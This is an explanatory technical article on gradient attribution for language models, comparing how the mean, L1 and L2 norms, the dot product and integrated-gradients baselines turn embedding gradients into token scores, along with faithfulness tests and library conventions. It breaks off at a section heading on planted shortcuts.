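# From Embedding Vectors to Token Scores: The Choice of Norm and Baseline in Gradient Attribution for Language Models

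## Why does a token's score depend on a norm and a baseline?

Input attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input mattered to that output. In a language model, the parts are tokens, the words and word fragments that software splits a text into before the model processes it. Developers use the scores mainly for debugging. For example, a sentiment classifier can do well on a test set by responding to a rating such as "3 out of 10" and little else in the review, and a list of its highest-scoring tokens may reveal that shortcut.

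Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran four common ones on a sentence from SST2, a collection of short film reviews labelled positive or negative. The classifier was BERT, an encoder model that processes a whole text at once. The token "eastwood" had the highest score in the sentence under Grad-L2, the lowest under gradient × input and LIME, and an intermediate score under integrated gradients. A developer who suspects that the model links certain names to a label could not tell from these scores whether this example supports or weakens that suspicion.

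LIME hides random subsets of the words and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. The other three methods start from gradients of the model's output. They differ in where they evaluate the gradient, what they multiply it by, and how they turn the result into one number.

Most comparisons of these choices concern classifiers like BERT, but researchers now run the same calculations on decoder-only models, which produce text one token at a time and underlie current chatbots. *ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) computed gradient × input for 239 of these models, and *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scored each prompt token by the L2 norm of a gradient.

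### From a token to a vector of gradients

A language model stores a vector of d numbers, called a token embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. In the standard-size BERT, d is 768. The first layer receives the embeddings of all the tokens in the text, together with information about their positions. After the last layer, a classifier produces a logit for each class, which is a raw score that can take any value. Another function converts the logits into probabilities between 0 and 1.

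Nobody can nudge a word slightly, but one can nudge an embedding. Suppose that one of the 768 numbers for "eastwood" rises by a tiny amount while everything else stays fixed. The change in the output, divided by the size of the nudge, is the partial derivative for that number. The 768 partial derivatives together form the gradient of the output with respect to that token. For a small change Δ in the embedding xᵢ of token i, as Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, the gradient gives a linear approximation:

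$$f(x_i + \Delta) \approx f(x_i) + \nabla_{x_i} f \cdot \Delta$$

One backward pass computes the gradients for every token. For a 20-token review, this produces 15,360 numbers, but the developer wants only 20, one score for each token.

The output f may be the logit or the probability. If f is the logit in a two-class model, the probability is p = σ(f), where σ is the sigmoid function, and the chain rule gives ∇p = p(1 − p)∇f. Every token shares the factor p(1 − p), so ranking tokens by gradient gives the same order for either output. Integrated gradients adds up gradients from many inputs, and the factor varies between them, so its ranking can change. Consistent with this, Bastings and colleagues found that switching between logits and probabilities affected integrated gradients but made little difference to the other gradient methods.

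### Three attribution vectors

The simplest attribution vector is the raw gradient. It measures sensitivity, meaning how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each entry of the embedding. It does not account for the entry's size.

Gradient × input accounts for the size of the embedding by multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding. Token i receives the vector with entries xᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂xᵢⱼ, where j runs over the embedding dimensions. The idea comes from linear models, where practitioners routinely multiply a coefficient by its feature's value to see how much the feature contributed. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the product a reasonable starting point for an attribution method, because the gradient plays the part of the coefficients in a deep network. Most papers on language sum the entries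 of each token's vector, which gives the dot product of its gradient and embedding.

Both vectors use the gradient at a single point, so they can miss an input's effect when the function is flat there. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the raw gradient and gradient × input are therefore both zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. This saturation problem may also affect a classifier that is already confident, when small changes to a decisive word hardly change the output.

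Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects gradients along a whole path. The path starts from a baseline embedding b, which stands for the absence of information, and runs in a straight line to the real input x. All the tokens move along it together. For entry j of token i the definition is

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij} = (x_{ij} - b_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

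where α measures how far along the path one has come. In practice software replaces the integral by an average over m evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij} \approx (x_{ij} - b_{ij}) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

In the plateau example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. Multiplying the average slope of one half by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. The discrete sum with 100 steps gives 0.98 if the slope at the corner counts as zero. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because its output was highly nonlinear.

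The attribution matched the change in output because integrated gradients satisfies completeness. This means that the attributions, summed over all tokens and dimensions, equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

$$\sum_i \sum_j \mathrm{IG}_{ij} = f(x) - f(b)$$

Completeness provides a practical check on m, which is too small if the sum of the scores is far from this difference. Completeness also means that the sum depends on the baseline b. If a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.95 and the baseline a probability of 0.50, the token scores should sum to 0.45. If the baseline's probability is 0.20 instead, they should sum to 0.75.

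Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) as the variables go from a baseline of 0 to x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller variable all along the straight path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the variables from baseline to input one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each variable one half. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues write that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

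### Where the two choices enter

Each of the three attribution vectors has 768 entries, which must be combined into one number to score a token. The method of combining them can change how tokens rank. Suppose a model has only three embedding dimensions, and token A has the attribution vector (3, −3, 1) while token B has (1, 1, 1). The signed mean is 0.33 for A and 1 for B, so B ranks first. The L1 norm, which is the sum of absolute values, is 7 for A and 3 for B. The L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares, is about 4.4 for A and 1.7 for B. A ranks first under both norms because the 3 and −3 no longer cancel.

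The literature has no settled convention for reducing a token's gradient to a score. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, list the mean, L1 norm and L2 norm of the gradient as the main options, with gradient × input as an alternative, and warn that the resulting explanations may contradict one another. In their sentiment prediction example, every method they tried marked the word "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and gradient × input showed it as counting against the positive class. Definitions of gradient × input also differ. Sun and colleagues take the absolute value of the dot product, which removes the sign that Lopardo and colleagues keep.

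The same issue arose earlier with images, where each pixel has three colour channels and a heatmap needs one value per pixel. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) took a norm over the channels for gradient heatmaps and noted that this loses the direction of the change. Three channels leave less room for cancellation than the hundreds of entries in a text embedding.

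The scores for "eastwood" need not contradict each other. Grad-L2 is the length of the gradient vector. Gradient × input is the dot product of that vector and the embedding, so it also depends on the angle between them. A token whose gradient is long and points away from its embedding will score high on Grad-L2 and low on gradient × input.

Integrated gradients also requires choosing a baseline, the point where the path starts. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that assigning credit to a cause always involves a comparison with the cause being absent. They use a black image as the baseline for images and recommend a vector of zeros for text, though they concede that this vector does not correspond to any valid input. Later work has also tried the embeddings of special tokens and the average embedding over the vocabulary. With any baseline, an entry of the token's embedding that equals the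 corresponding baseline entry receives an attribution of exactly zero, because the factor xᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ is zero.

The raw gradient needs no baseline, but gradient × input implicitly uses the zero vector as one, because multiplying by xᵢ is the same as multiplying by xᵢ − 0. If the gradient were constant along the path from the zero vector to the input, integrated gradients and gradient × input would give the same scores.

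### Faithfulness and erasure tests

Calling one choice better than another requires a standard. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that looks sensible but does not match what drove the prediction. The judge may be worse off than with no explanation, because people tend to trust an explanation that looks sensible. They conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation.

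A model's "reasoning process" is hard to observe, so most tests measure its behaviour instead. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour on a particular input. An erasure metric measures this by removing tokens and recording how the output changes. The two most common versions come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which annotators had marked the evidence for each answer. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted class for the full text x, and let r be the top-scoring tokens.

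- Comprehensiveness is p(x) − p(x without r). A large drop means that the prediction depended on those tokens, so higher is better.
- Sufficiency is p(x) − p(r alone). A small drop means that those tokens are enough to support the prediction, so lower is better.

Both require a decision about how many tokens count as the top ones. DeYoung and colleagues first set the number to the average length of the human-marked evidence in each dataset. To avoid depending on a single cut-off, they also adapted a measure from Samek and colleagues, who had replaced small blocks of an image with random pixels, most relevant block first, and tracked the fall in the classifier's output. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall across the steps:

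$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big[\, p(x) - p(x^{(k)}) \,\big]$$

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k removals and L is the number of removal steps. Researchers then average the result over a dataset. For text, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and calculate sufficiency over the same five groups.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "a slow but moving film" a 0.90 probability of being positive. One set of token scores ranks "moving" first and "slow" second, while another ranks "film" first and "moving" second.

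| | "moving", then "slow" | "film", then "moving" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the top token | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Probability without the top two | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Probability with only the top token | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Comprehensiveness (top token) | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Sufficiency (top token) | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| AOPC (two removals) | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The first AOPC is (0 + 0.55 + 0.40) / 3 and the second is (0 + 0.02 + 0.60) / 3. The second ranking produces the larger fall after two removals but has the lower AOPC, because AOPC also counts the fall after the first removal. In the first ranking, deleting "slow" raises the probability from 0.35 to 0.50 because "slow" was evidence against a positive label.

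The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness matters in practice because the two can rank methods in opposite orders. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared three sources of token scores for one BERT-based classifier: attention weights (the weights by which a layer of the model mixes information from different tokens), gradients, and LIME. Attention agreed best with the human-marked evidence (0.417), followed by gradients (0.385) and LIME (0.280). Comprehensiveness, averaged over the five groups, was highest for LIME (0.187), followed by gradients (0.142) and attention (0.129), compared with 0.058 for random scores.

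The two erasure metrics can also conflict. In the same experiment, gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness but lost on sufficiency (0.112 against 0.097, where lower is better). Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible, and trace them to whether an explanation is meant to identify tokens the prediction depends on or tokens that suffice for it. Erasure also feeds the model damaged texts unlike those it was trained on, so a drop in the output may partly reflect the unusual input.

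## What does each way of collapsing the vector measure?

Every aggregation of a gradient corresponds to some change in the token's embedding. Let g be the gradient for one token, x its embedding and δ a change to that embedding. By the linear approximation, the output changes by about g · δ. The signed mean, the L1 and L2 norms and the dot product follow from different choices of δ, so they can rank the same tokens in different orders. Three invented tokens with four embedding dimensions show how different:

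| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −3, 2, −2) | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (2, −1, −1, −1) |
| Embedding | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 2) | (2, −1, 0, −1) |
| Signed mean of the gradient | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| L1 norm of the gradient | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 5.10 | 1.73 | 2.65 |
| Dot product of gradient and embedding | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| L2 norm of the entrywise product | 5.10 | 1.41 | 4.24 |

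Token A ranks first under all the norms, B under the signed mean and C under the dot product.

### Small changes to the embedding

Suppose that every entry of the embedding rises by the same small amount ε. The output then changes by about

$$g \cdot (\varepsilon, \dots, \varepsilon) = \varepsilon \sum_j g_j = \varepsilon\, d\, \bar{g}$$

where ḡ is the signed mean. The signed mean of a raw gradient is therefore the output's sensitivity to moving all the dimensions up together. For token B, raising all four entries by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.3.

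This direction has no linguistic meaning. Replacing one word with another raises some entries and lowers others, by different amounts. There is also no general reason for gradients to point that way. In 768 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a randomly oriented gradient and this direction is typically about 0.04 in size, so the signed mean reflects almost none of the gradient's length. Token A has the longest gradient of the three, but its signed mean is zero because the gradient is perpendicular to this direction.

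The L2 norm comes from allowing every direction and limiting only the length of the change to ε. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths, so

$$g \cdot \delta \;\le\; \|g\|_2\, \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon\, \|g\|_2$$

Both inequalities become equalities when δ points along the gradient and has length ε, that is, when δ = εg/‖g‖₂. Hence

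$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon\, \|g\|_2$$

The L2 norm is the largest first-order change (the change predicted by the linear approximation) that a perturbation of fixed length can cause. Liu and colleagues prove this for decoder-only models to justify scoring prompt tokens by an L2 norm. Their output is the model's final hidden state projected onto a chosen direction. If that direction is the row of output weights for a particular next token, the projection is that token's logit.

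The L2 norm describes the typical effect of a perturbation as well as the worst case. If δ has length ε and a random direction, the root-mean-square change in the output is ε‖g‖₂/√d. The factor 1/√d is the same for every token, so both cases rank the tokens in the same order. This matters because the most damaging direction may not lead towards any real word, so the worst case alone would seem an odd basis for an explanation.

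For the L1 norm, the limit applies to each dimension separately: no entry may move by more than ε. The largest change then comes from moving every entry by the full ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

$$\max_{|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon} g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_j |g_j| = \varepsilon\, \|g\|_1$$

The L1 norm favours gradients that are spread over many dimensions more than the L2 norm does. The gradient (2, 0, 0, 0) has an L1 and L2 norm of 2, while (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) has a smaller L2 norm of 1.8 but a larger L1 norm of 3.6. The two norms will usually rank tokens the same way if the gradients of all tokens are about equally spread out. For instance, if the entries of a d-dimensional gradient follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the L1 norm is about √(2d/π) times the L2 norm. That factor is roughly 22 for every token when d is 768,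 and multiplying every score by the same factor doesn't change the ranking.

### Setting the embedding to zero

Deleting a token is a much larger change than a nudge. One crude way to represent it is to set the embedding to zero, which means choosing δ = −x. The linear approximation gives

$$f(x) - f(0) \approx g \cdot x$$

so the dot product estimates how much the output would fall if the token's embedding became the zero vector while the other tokens stayed in place. In the example, the estimated fall is 6 for token C and 2 for token B. For token A it is zero, because A's gradient is perpendicular to its embedding. A negative dot product means that the output should rise.

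The estimate is exact for a linear model. In a neural network, it assumes that the slope at x stays constant all the way to the zero vector, which is often far away. Integrated gradients avoids that assumption, but it moves all the tokens to the baseline together, so a token's summed score is its share of the total change, not the effect of removing that token alone.

Some papers multiply the gradient by the embedding entrywise and then take the L2 norm of the result instead of its sum. This score measures how sensitive the output is to proportional changes in individual entries of the embedding. If each entry changes from xⱼ to xⱼ(1 + ηⱼ), the output changes by about Σ ηⱼxⱼgⱼ. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the largest possible value of this sum is ε times the score when the vector η has length at most ε. Setting the embedding to zero corresponds to ηⱼ = −1 for every j, and the estimated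 fall in the output is then the dot product again.

Both scores are called "gradient × input". Wang and colleagues use the dot product. In their benchmark, Liu and colleagues use the norm of the entrywise product for the gradient × input baseline, and they also take the norm of the integrated gradients vector. For token A, the dot product is 0 and the norm is 5.10, so a result about one version may not hold for the other.

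The choice also affects studies that use gradient × input to evaluate other attribution methods. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) judged attention-based scores for BERT by their rank correlation with the norm of the entrywise product. On the film reviews of SST2, the correlation was −0.11 for raw attention weights combined across layers and 0.77 for their own method. Their method also takes norms, so neither its scores nor the reference scores have signs. If they had used the dot product as the reference, some tokens would have had negative scores, and a method that produces only positive scores could have matched the full ranking only by putting those tokens last.

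### Changing the coordinates

The axes of an embedding space are partly arbitrary. Suppose someone multiplies every embedding by a rotation matrix Q and inserts the reverse rotation Qᵀ right after the model looks the embeddings up. The model's output stays the same for every text, but each token's embedding x becomes Qx and its gradient g becomes Qg.

Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so ‖Qg‖₂ = ‖g‖₂ and (Qg) · (Qx) = g · x. The L2 norm of the gradient and the dot product survive. The other scores depend on individual entries and generally change. Rotating the first two dimensions by 45 degrees, which turns a pair (a, b) into ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), has this effect on the three tokens:

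| | Before (A, B, C) | After (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean of the gradient | 0, 0.75, −0.25 | 1.06, 0.60, 0.21 |
| L1 norm of the gradient | 10, 3, 5 | 8.24, 2.41, 4.83 |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 5.10, 1.73, 2.65 | 5.10, 1.73, 2.65 |
| Dot product | 0, 2, 6 | 0, 2, 6 |
| L2 norm of the entrywise product | 5.10, 1.41, 4.24 | 2.83, 2.00, 4.64 |

The signed mean now ranks A first instead of B, and the norm of the entrywise product ranks C first instead of A. The L1 order stays the same here, but the rotation can reverse it for other gradients. For example, the two-dimensional gradients (1, 1) and (1.8, 0) have L1 norms of 2 and 1.8 before the same rotation, and 1.41 and 2.55 after it.

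If a score changes when the embedding axes are rotated, that counts against it, because the model's behaviour has not changed. This objection is weaker for a trained network than for an abstract function. Layer normalisation, for example, treats the axes individually, so a network's own axes may have some significance. Even so, using the L2 norm of the gradient or the dot product avoids the need to justify a choice of axes.

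Other changes of coordinates affect these two scores differently. Doubling one dimension of every embedding and having the model halve it again halves the matching gradient entry, which changes the L2 norm but not the dot product. Adding the same vector c to every embedding and having the model subtract it leaves the gradients and their norms the same, but changes each dot product by g · c, because the zero vector now stands for a different point in the original space. With c = (0, −2, 2, 0), the dot product for token A rises from 0 to 10, overtaking B and C, which stay at 2 and 6. Summed integrated gradients stays the same under all of these changes if the baseline moves along with the embeddings, since a straight path stays straight and the slope along it doesn't change.

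### Two meanings of "mean"

Papers often list "mean" and "L2" as two ways to aggregate any attribution vector. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022), for example, gives one formula for the mean, (1/d) Σ uₖ, where u is either the raw gradient or gradient × input. The same formula measures different things in the two cases.

The signed mean of a raw gradient measures the sensitivity to raising all the dimensions together. For gradient × input, the signed mean is the dot product divided by d, the number of dimensions, and for integrated gradients it is the token's total attribution divided by d. Dividing by d doesn't change the ranking of tokens within a model. For tokens A, B and C, the signed mean of the gradient is 0, 0.75 and −0.25, but the signed mean of gradient × input is 0, 0.5 and 1.5. Evidence that the mean works badly for raw gradients therefore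 doesn't apply to the mean of integrated gradients.

"Mean" has a further use for the average of the absolute values, which is the L1 norm divided by d.

The mean of integrated gradients also preserves completeness up to the factor d. Suppose the three tokens form the whole input and the model is linear. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline then matches gradient × input, so the sums are 0, 2 and 6, and their total of 8 equals the change in the output. The means total 2, which is 8 divided by the four dimensions. In a model with 768 dimensions, a difference of 0.45 in the output would give means that total about 0.0006. Sums are therefore easier to read, and they can be compared between models with different embedding sizes.

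Taking the L2 norm of integrated gradients loses both the sign and completeness. The norms for A, B and C total about 10.8, which does not correspond to any change in the output. If C's gradient had the opposite sign, the difference in the output would be −4 instead of 8, but the norms would be the same. The completeness check on the number of integration steps therefore has to come before the norm is taken.

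### When to keep the sign

Signed scores suit questions about direction, such as which words made a classifier call a review negative and which counted against that label. *Salience Maps for Text* gives an example in a tutorial for the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), which displays token scores for text models. Changing "a sometimes tedious film" to "a sometimes exciting film" switched the classifier's label from negative to positive with high confidence. The signed scores changed substantially, but the L2 norms of the gradients stayed almost the same. This is reasonable for a norm, since either adjective can matter a great deal to the output, but it hides the difference a developer would most likely want to see.

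There is also a theoretical argument for the dot product, at least in a very small model. Lopardo and colleagues derive the gradient of a classifier with a single attention layer. With one attention head, the model's output is f = Σ αₜ W vₜ. Here αₜ is the attention weight on token t, vₜ is the "value" vector that the layer computes from the token's embedding, and W is the final linear layer. Multiplying their gradient by the embedding eₜ gives

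$$e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t W v_t + \frac{\alpha_t\, (q \cdot k_t)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{att}}}}\, W (v_t - \bar{v})$$

where v̄ is the attention-weighted average of the value vectors, and q and kₜ are the query and key vectors, of dimension d_att, that determine the attention weight. The term αₜWvₜ is exactly what token t adds to the output. The remaining term reflects the fact that changing the embedding also changes how much attention the token receives.

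Taking a norm of the gradient loses this correspondence. The part of the gradient that produces αₜWvₜ is αₜ times a vector that is the same for every token. Its norm therefore ranks tokens by attention weight alone, regardless of what they add to the output. In real language models, which have many layers, the dot product no longer contains such an exact contribution.

A signed score is useful only if the sign is right. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, found that summing the raw gradient's entries and taking its dot product with the embedding often gave opposite signs for the same word. Token C shows how this can happen. Its gradient sums to −1, but the gradient and embedding are both negative in some positions, where their products are positive, so the dot product is 6.

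Sushil and colleagues studied LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text one word at a time, trained on synthetic medical documents with a known labelling rule. A document counted as septic if it mentioned an infection and at least two signs of inflammation, none of them negated. One non-septic document contained the phrase "negative for infection". The dot product gave "negative" and "infection" high positive scores for the non-septic label, and gave "altered mental status" and "hyperglycemia" negative scores, as the rule would suggest. The summed gradient's pattern of positive and negative scores did not fit the rule. They examined this pattern in only one document, but the dot product also recovered more of the rule's words across the test set.

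The dot product can get signs wrong too. For one sentence in the Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial, gradient × input gave the opposite signs to the other methods. The tutorial advises against relying much on gradient × input for its small sentiment model.

Signs also depend on which output is being explained. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* compares attributions for the top class's score with attributions for the loss, the quantity that training minimises. If p is the probability of the correct class, the loss is −log p and its gradient is −∇p/p. Switching from the probability to the loss therefore reverses the ranking by signed mean or dot product, while the ranking by any norm stays the same. For decoder-only models answering multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues use the log-probability of each answer option to compute a separate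 dot-product score for each question token, so a token can count in favour of one option and against another.

### When to use magnitudes

Magnitudes help find any token the output is sensitive to, because positive and negative entries cannot cancel. Token A has a dot product of zero, yet a small change to its embedding can affect the output more than an equally small change to B or C. If someone is checking whether a model responds to a patient's ethnicity, missing such a token may be worse than flagging a few harmless ones. Taking the absolute value of the dot product still gives token A a score of zero, because the entries cancel before the absolute value is taken.

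The L2 norm of the gradient also needs no baseline, unlike the dot product, which implicitly uses the zero vector as one. But the norm measures only the effect of small changes, and replacing or deleting a word is not small.

For some outputs a signed score is not available at all. A decoder-only model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one may want to know which prompt tokens influence that whole distribution. Liu and colleagues measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Since the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, its gradient there is zero, and every first-order score would be zero too. The leading behaviour is quadratic:

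$$\mathrm{KL}(\delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} F_t\, \delta$$

Here Fₜ is a matrix that describes how sharply the distribution responds to changes in token t's embedding. A change δ and its opposite −δ have the same effect in this formula, so the result has no sign to indicate direction. Averaging over random directions gives a weighted sum of squared L2 norms, and Liu and colleagues keep only the norm with the largest weight to save computation.

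For debugging a classifier, a reasonable compromise is to report both a signed score and the L2 norm of the gradient. The signed score, either the dot product or summed integrated gradients, shows the direction of a token's effect. The L2 norm shows where the output may be sensitive to a token despite its low signed score.

### Conventions in papers and software

Researchers working on text adopted all of these aggregations within a few years. According to Bastings and colleagues, Denil and colleagues used the dot product in the mid-2010s, and Li and colleagues (2016) used the mean absolute value, which ranks tokens in the same order as the L1 norm. Poerner and colleagues (2018) and Arras and colleagues (2019) used the L2 norm. Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021) used the signed mean, citing Atanasova and colleagues (2020).

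Other accounts credit these scores somewhat differently. Sushil and colleagues trace the L2 norm to two 2016 papers, one by Bansal and colleagues and one by Hechtlinger, and list Arras and colleagues among those who use the dot product. Lopardo and colleagues credit Atanasova and colleagues with both the mean and the L2 norm. A citation to one of these papers therefore does not always identify the score.

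Software libraries have their own conventions:

- Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, sums over the embedding dimension in its gradient class for large language models. A comment in the code gives the reason: "the author of IG uses sum". The class accepts integrated gradients and two related methods, all of which multiply gradients by an input or by its difference from a baseline. It does not accept raw gradients, so the sum never measures the arbitrary direction described above.
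- The Learning Interpretability Tool ties the aggregation to the method. Its "Grad L2 Norm" produces scores from 0 to 1, while "Grad · Input" and integrated gradients produce scores from −1 to 1. A norm has no natural upper limit, so the tool must be rescaling the scores, and a token with a score of 0.8 in one sentence need not matter more than a token with 0.6 in another.
- Inseq, a library for models that generate text, has "mean" as the default in its general aggregation class. The description of the same class refers instead to summing and renormalising, and a setting stored with a particular output can override the default. The class also normalises the aggregated scores unless the user turns this off, which breaks completeness even for sums. Users can choose among several functions, including the sum, the L2 norm and the entry with the largest absolute value, as listed in Inseq's *aggregation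 functions* (2023).

The gradient code in ferret, a library for comparing explanation methods, sums over the embedding dimension, as Captum does. A Google tutorial on LIT instead uses the L2 norm of the gradient for generative models, on the grounds that it is simple, efficient and widely used. Two people who explain the same model with default settings can therefore get signed scores from one tool and magnitudes from another. A paper that reports "gradient attributions" needs to name the vector, the aggregation and any rescaling so that others can reproduce its rankings.

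### From tokens to words and passages

A tokenizer may split a long or rare word into several tokens, but readers usually want one score for the word. With norms, we can either add the norms of the pieces or add their gradients and take the norm of the result, and the two methods can rank words differently. Suppose a word has two pieces with gradients (3, 4) and (3, −4), each with an L2 norm of 5. The sum of the norms is 10, but the norm of the summed gradient (6, 0) is 6. A one-token word with the gradient (0, 8) would rank below this word by the sum of norms and above it by the norm of the sum.

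The perturbation argument gives each option a meaning:

- The sum of the norms, 10, is the largest change when each piece may move by a distance ε in its own best direction.
- The norm of the sum, 6, is the largest change when both pieces must move by the same vector.
- The square root of the sum of squared norms, about 7.1, is the largest change when the pieces share a total distance of ε between them.

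All three values are multiplied by ε. The norm of the sum is the hardest of the three to justify because it assumes that all pieces of a word move by the same vector, even though each piece has its own embedding. For the L1 norm, summing the norms of the pieces gives the same result as taking one norm over all their entries.

Signed scores are simpler to merge. The sum of the dot products estimates the effect of setting all the pieces to zero at once, and it is the same whether the dimensions or the pieces are added first. Summing integrated gradients over the pieces also preserves completeness.

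Not every tool merges by summing, though. By default, Inseq merges a span of tokens by keeping the score with the largest absolute value, sign included. Pieces with scores of 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1 become −0.7, whereas their sum is −0.3. Sushil and colleagues average over the tokens of a phrase. Their formula for the L2 norm also omits the square root, which doesn't change the ranking of single tokens but can change the ranking of phrases. For example, two tokens with norms of 3 and 3 have a higher average than two with norms of 1 and 4.5, but a lower average once the norms are squared.

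The same problem grows with longer passages. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024) presents a LIT module that groups token scores into words, sentences and paragraphs, so a developer can see which example in a long prompt influenced an answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) includes a baseline that sums the L1 norms of the gradients for all the tokens in a source. When norms are summed, length alone can raise a score. For example, 20 tokens with a norm of 1 each outrank a single decisive token with a norm of 10.

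Averaging removes this advantage but dilutes the effect of a single decisive word in a long passage. *GBC* (2026), which estimates how much one AI agent's text influenced another agent's output, defines both an average and a maximum over tokens, for the L1 norm of the gradient and for the product of the gradient and the input. The maximum avoids this dilution, but it gives a passage with one decisive word the same score as a passage with ten.

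## Does the L2 norm give more faithful scores than the mean?

In most experiments on BERT and similar classifiers, the L2 norm gives more faithful scores than the mean, often by a wide margin. Nearly all of this evidence comes from four papers published between 2020 and 2022, so it predates most models now in use. The papers also differ in what they collapse into a token score (the raw gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients), and their "mean" is not always a signed mean.

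### Masking tokens in three tasks

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared mean and L2 aggregation on three tasks. In e-SNLI, the classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The other two tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, which averaged 835 tokens, and of tweets, which averaged about 20. For each task, they trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words. They trained each model five times with different random seeds.

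In their summary table, gradient × input for BERT on e-SNLI scored 0.364 with the mean and 0.796 with the L2 norm, compared with 0.201 for random scores. These figures average five properties, only one of which is faithfulness. The others are agreement with the words that human annotators marked (plausibility), how well the scores predict the classifier's confidence, and two measures of whether similar internal activations go with similar scores, one across models and one across texts.

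The appendix reports faithfulness separately. Atanasova and colleagues masked the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, then the top 20%, and so on up to the whole text. They recorded the classifier's performance at each step and took the area under the resulting curve. A lower area is better, because performance falls faster when the masked tokens matter more. For gradient × input, the areas were:

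| | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, mean | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 |
| BERT, L2 norm | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 |
| CNN, mean | 47.06 | 62.05 | 64.45 |
| CNN, L2 norm | 31.55 | 49.20 | 35.86 |
| LSTM, mean | 49.52 | 43.57 | 48.71 |
| LSTM, L2 norm | 37.95 | 36.03 | 36.75 |

The L2 norm gives a smaller area than the mean in all nine settings, by 7.5 to 28.6 points. For BERT on e-SNLI and the tweets, the mean did about as well as random scores (56.05 and 56.45), while the L2 norm cut the area by about a third. Only the gaps within one architecture and task are meaningful, because a weaker classifier has less performance to lose. The LSTM, for example, already classified film reviews poorly before masking.

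The film reviews support the norm less than the table suggests. For BERT, random scores had an area of 49.26, slightly better than the norm's 50.22. The norm therefore beat the mean because the mean did worse than chance, rather than because the norm found the decisive words. The test set also had only 199 reviews, and the standard deviation across the five copies of BERT was almost 9 points for both the norm and the mean.

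For gradient × input on the CNN, the mean did better on one of the other properties, indicating the classifier's confidence. The mean's signed scores may suit this purpose because confidence depends on the balance of evidence for and against a class.

### Planted shortcuts

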